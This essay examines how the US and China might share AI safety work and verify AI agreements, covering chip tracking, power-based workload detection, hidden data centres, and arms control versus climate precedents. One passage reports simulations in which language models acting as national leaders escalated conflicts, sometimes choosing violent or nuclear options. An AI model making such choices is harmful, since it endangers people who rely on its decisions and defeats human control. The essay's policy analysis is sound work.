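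The same overlap exists in training. Developers use human feedback to make models better behaved, but this also makes them more useful. Sheehan would accept some of this spillover, and thinks even an adversary should have a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. In practice, such gains are harder to compare because safety and capability have no common unit. Stafford and colleagues also found that a state may be tempted to take more risks with a safer system.

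Bucknall and colleagues base these judgements on argument and past examples, not experiments. They compare the risks of sharing but don't measure the benefits, and the safest subjects to share may not be the most useful. Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable things the two governments could exchange is how they test a model's ability to discover new pathogens or evade human control. By Bucknall and colleagues' criteria, the pathogen tests are among the most sensitive. Tests for false or biased answers are much easier to share, but they have little to do with catastrophic risks.

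American and Chinese researchers cooperate without waiting for their governments. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and it still was when Bucknall and colleagues did their analysis. Most American AI safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author.

### What would verification have to show?

A limit that costs a state military power will not last if its rival can secretly ignore it. Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking an AI agreement into four claims that a state would have to prove:

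- its declared models came from the training it described, and their outputs came from those models;
- the models have the properties that the rules require, such as an acceptable test result;
- its known data centres did no other large-scale AI work;
- it has no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips large enough to break the rules.

A state trying to cheat would choose whichever of these checks was easiest to fake, so the system is only about as strong as the weakest one.

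Checking the four claims would not require inspectors to read a war plan or copy a model's weights. In principle, a computer that both sides had helped to secure could examine the records inside a military data centre and report only whether they matched the declaration. This would be an AI equivalent of the cable at Semipalatinsk. But both governments would have to trust the computer, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. The agreement would also have to include military data centres in the checks.

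#### Methods that exist and methods that do not

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying. States could start using these soon, but nobody knows how well they would work, because their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Military programmes can choose their staff for loyalty and punish anyone who talks.

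The other three layers are technical. Security features inside the chips could record what they do, devices on the cables between chips could intercept the data passing through, and sensors could measure signs such as power use. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect states could get around all three layers until researchers have built and tested them properly. Those tests should be demanding, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

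Ansari rated 20 hardware methods for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Tamper-resistant hardware that counts a chip's operations, for instance, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari warns that chip production may no longer be concentrated in so few places by then.

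Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use is further along. It has reached 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but Ansari found no systematic tests against operators trying to disguise their work. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, most accusations could be false, and between suspicious rivals false accusations could do as much damage as missed violations. If inspectors check 1,000 computing jobs, 20 of which are forbidden, and the software is right about 95 per cent of both kinds, it will flag 19 forbidden jobs and 49 innocent ones, so nearly three in four accusations will be false.

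Two recent papers address parts of the problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, one of the chips that American rules control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that neither side has to trust the chips inside. The record would be evidence of how a state used its computers, but determining whether that use was allowed would require other methods.

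If there is no method that both sides trust, states could switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, with inspectors from rival countries confirming that the hardware has no power. A shutdown is easy to check, but the state loses all the useful work the chips could have done.

#### Finding what a state has hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden data centres will be the first task to fail. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. A site near the detection limit could therefore train a model large enough to count as frontier AI under several countries' rules.

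Public records help to track AI chips, but they leave large gaps. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular buildings, although it looked only for large sites. Governments with spies and better satellites could locate more, but they would also face a state that was trying to hide its chips.

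New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. If states tracked every chip from the factory onwards, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. The number of untracked chips grows every month, so an earlier agreement would leave fewer to find.

#### Rules about weapons and behaviour

Limits on military AI are harder to check than general limits on large models. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that limits on computing power might work better for military systems than for AI in general, because they suspect that more computation is more closely linked to risk in weapons. They present this as a hypothesis to test. Baker and colleagues note that small models are often enough for narrow military tasks, which is a reason to doubt it. Their methods for checking compliance apply to work that uses thousands of chips for months, so a state could comply fully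 and still train a drone to pick targets.

No one can yet verify how a model will behave in a crisis, either. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which language models acted as national leaders in simulated conflicts. In one study, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. An inspector could confirm which model a command post was running and still have no reliable way to rule out such a decision.

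Nuclear inspectors have had an easier task than AI researchers. A 1987 treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI researchers have no comparable measurement for a dangerous intention, and their methods for studying a model's internals do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

### Is arms control the better model?

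Some critics think climate is the wrong precedent altogether. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues this by ranking each state's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). On climate, cutting emissions together eventually becomes the best outcome for every state, because the damage from pollution grows until nobody gains by continuing to pollute. On AI, cooperation remains second best, because a state that races while its rival holds back gets a 4, and that payoff doesn't shrink over time. On this view, AI diplomacy can't build trust as slowly as climate diplomacy can.

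Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue for arms control instead. They chose nuclear agreements as their main model because these dealt with a threat to human survival and because hostile superpowers built checks that both accepted.

Arms control also has problems as a model for AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, which require large, visible facilities and changed over decades, whereas private companies lead the development of AI, which is digital and changes within months. The essay on climate and AI adds that a state hit by a nuclear attack can still retaliate, but a state that loses the race to superintelligence may have no way to respond. Fujimoto and Benz accept that the Biological Weapons Convention is a worrying parallel, since decades of talks have failed to give it a system of verification. They even think it may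 be too early for AI arms control, and that states could begin by being more open about their military AI. Nuclear arms control has itself weakened with the expiry in February 2026 of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

The critics' ranking of outcomes is also open to challenge. It is too optimistic about climate diplomacy, because the United States left as the damage grew, long after cooperation should have become the obvious choice. On AI, it assumes, as the essay acknowledges, that a state which races alone will control what it builds. If racing makes loss of control likely, winning is worth less and the two states are in an assurance game, where each prefers to cooperate if the other does. Strong evidence that developers cannot reliably control advanced systems could therefore make cooperation on AI more attractive, as the essay says mounting damage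 does for climate.

Arms control is the better guide to what states will demand before they give up military power and how they might check on one another. Climate treaties are more useful for understanding how elections can reverse a commitment, industries can resist one, and states can leave without penalty. Those problems would remain even if governments called the agreement arms control. Fujimoto and Benz also draw on the climate precedent, citing a proposal for a body like the IPCC to assess AI agreements.

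Climate history also shows the risk of deciding too early which state will wreck an agreement. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on what AI safety can learn from the climate movement, says many campaigners once saw China as delaying or sabotaging climate action. China had refused binding targets for years and helped cause the collapse of the Copenhagen summit in 2009. It now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable energy than all other countries combined. The essay describes a similar suspicion of China in debates about AI. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because clean energy made money for Chinese manufacturers and did not require Beijing to give up military power. Chinese and American AI companies would need a comparable reward for safety before either government could expect the same change.
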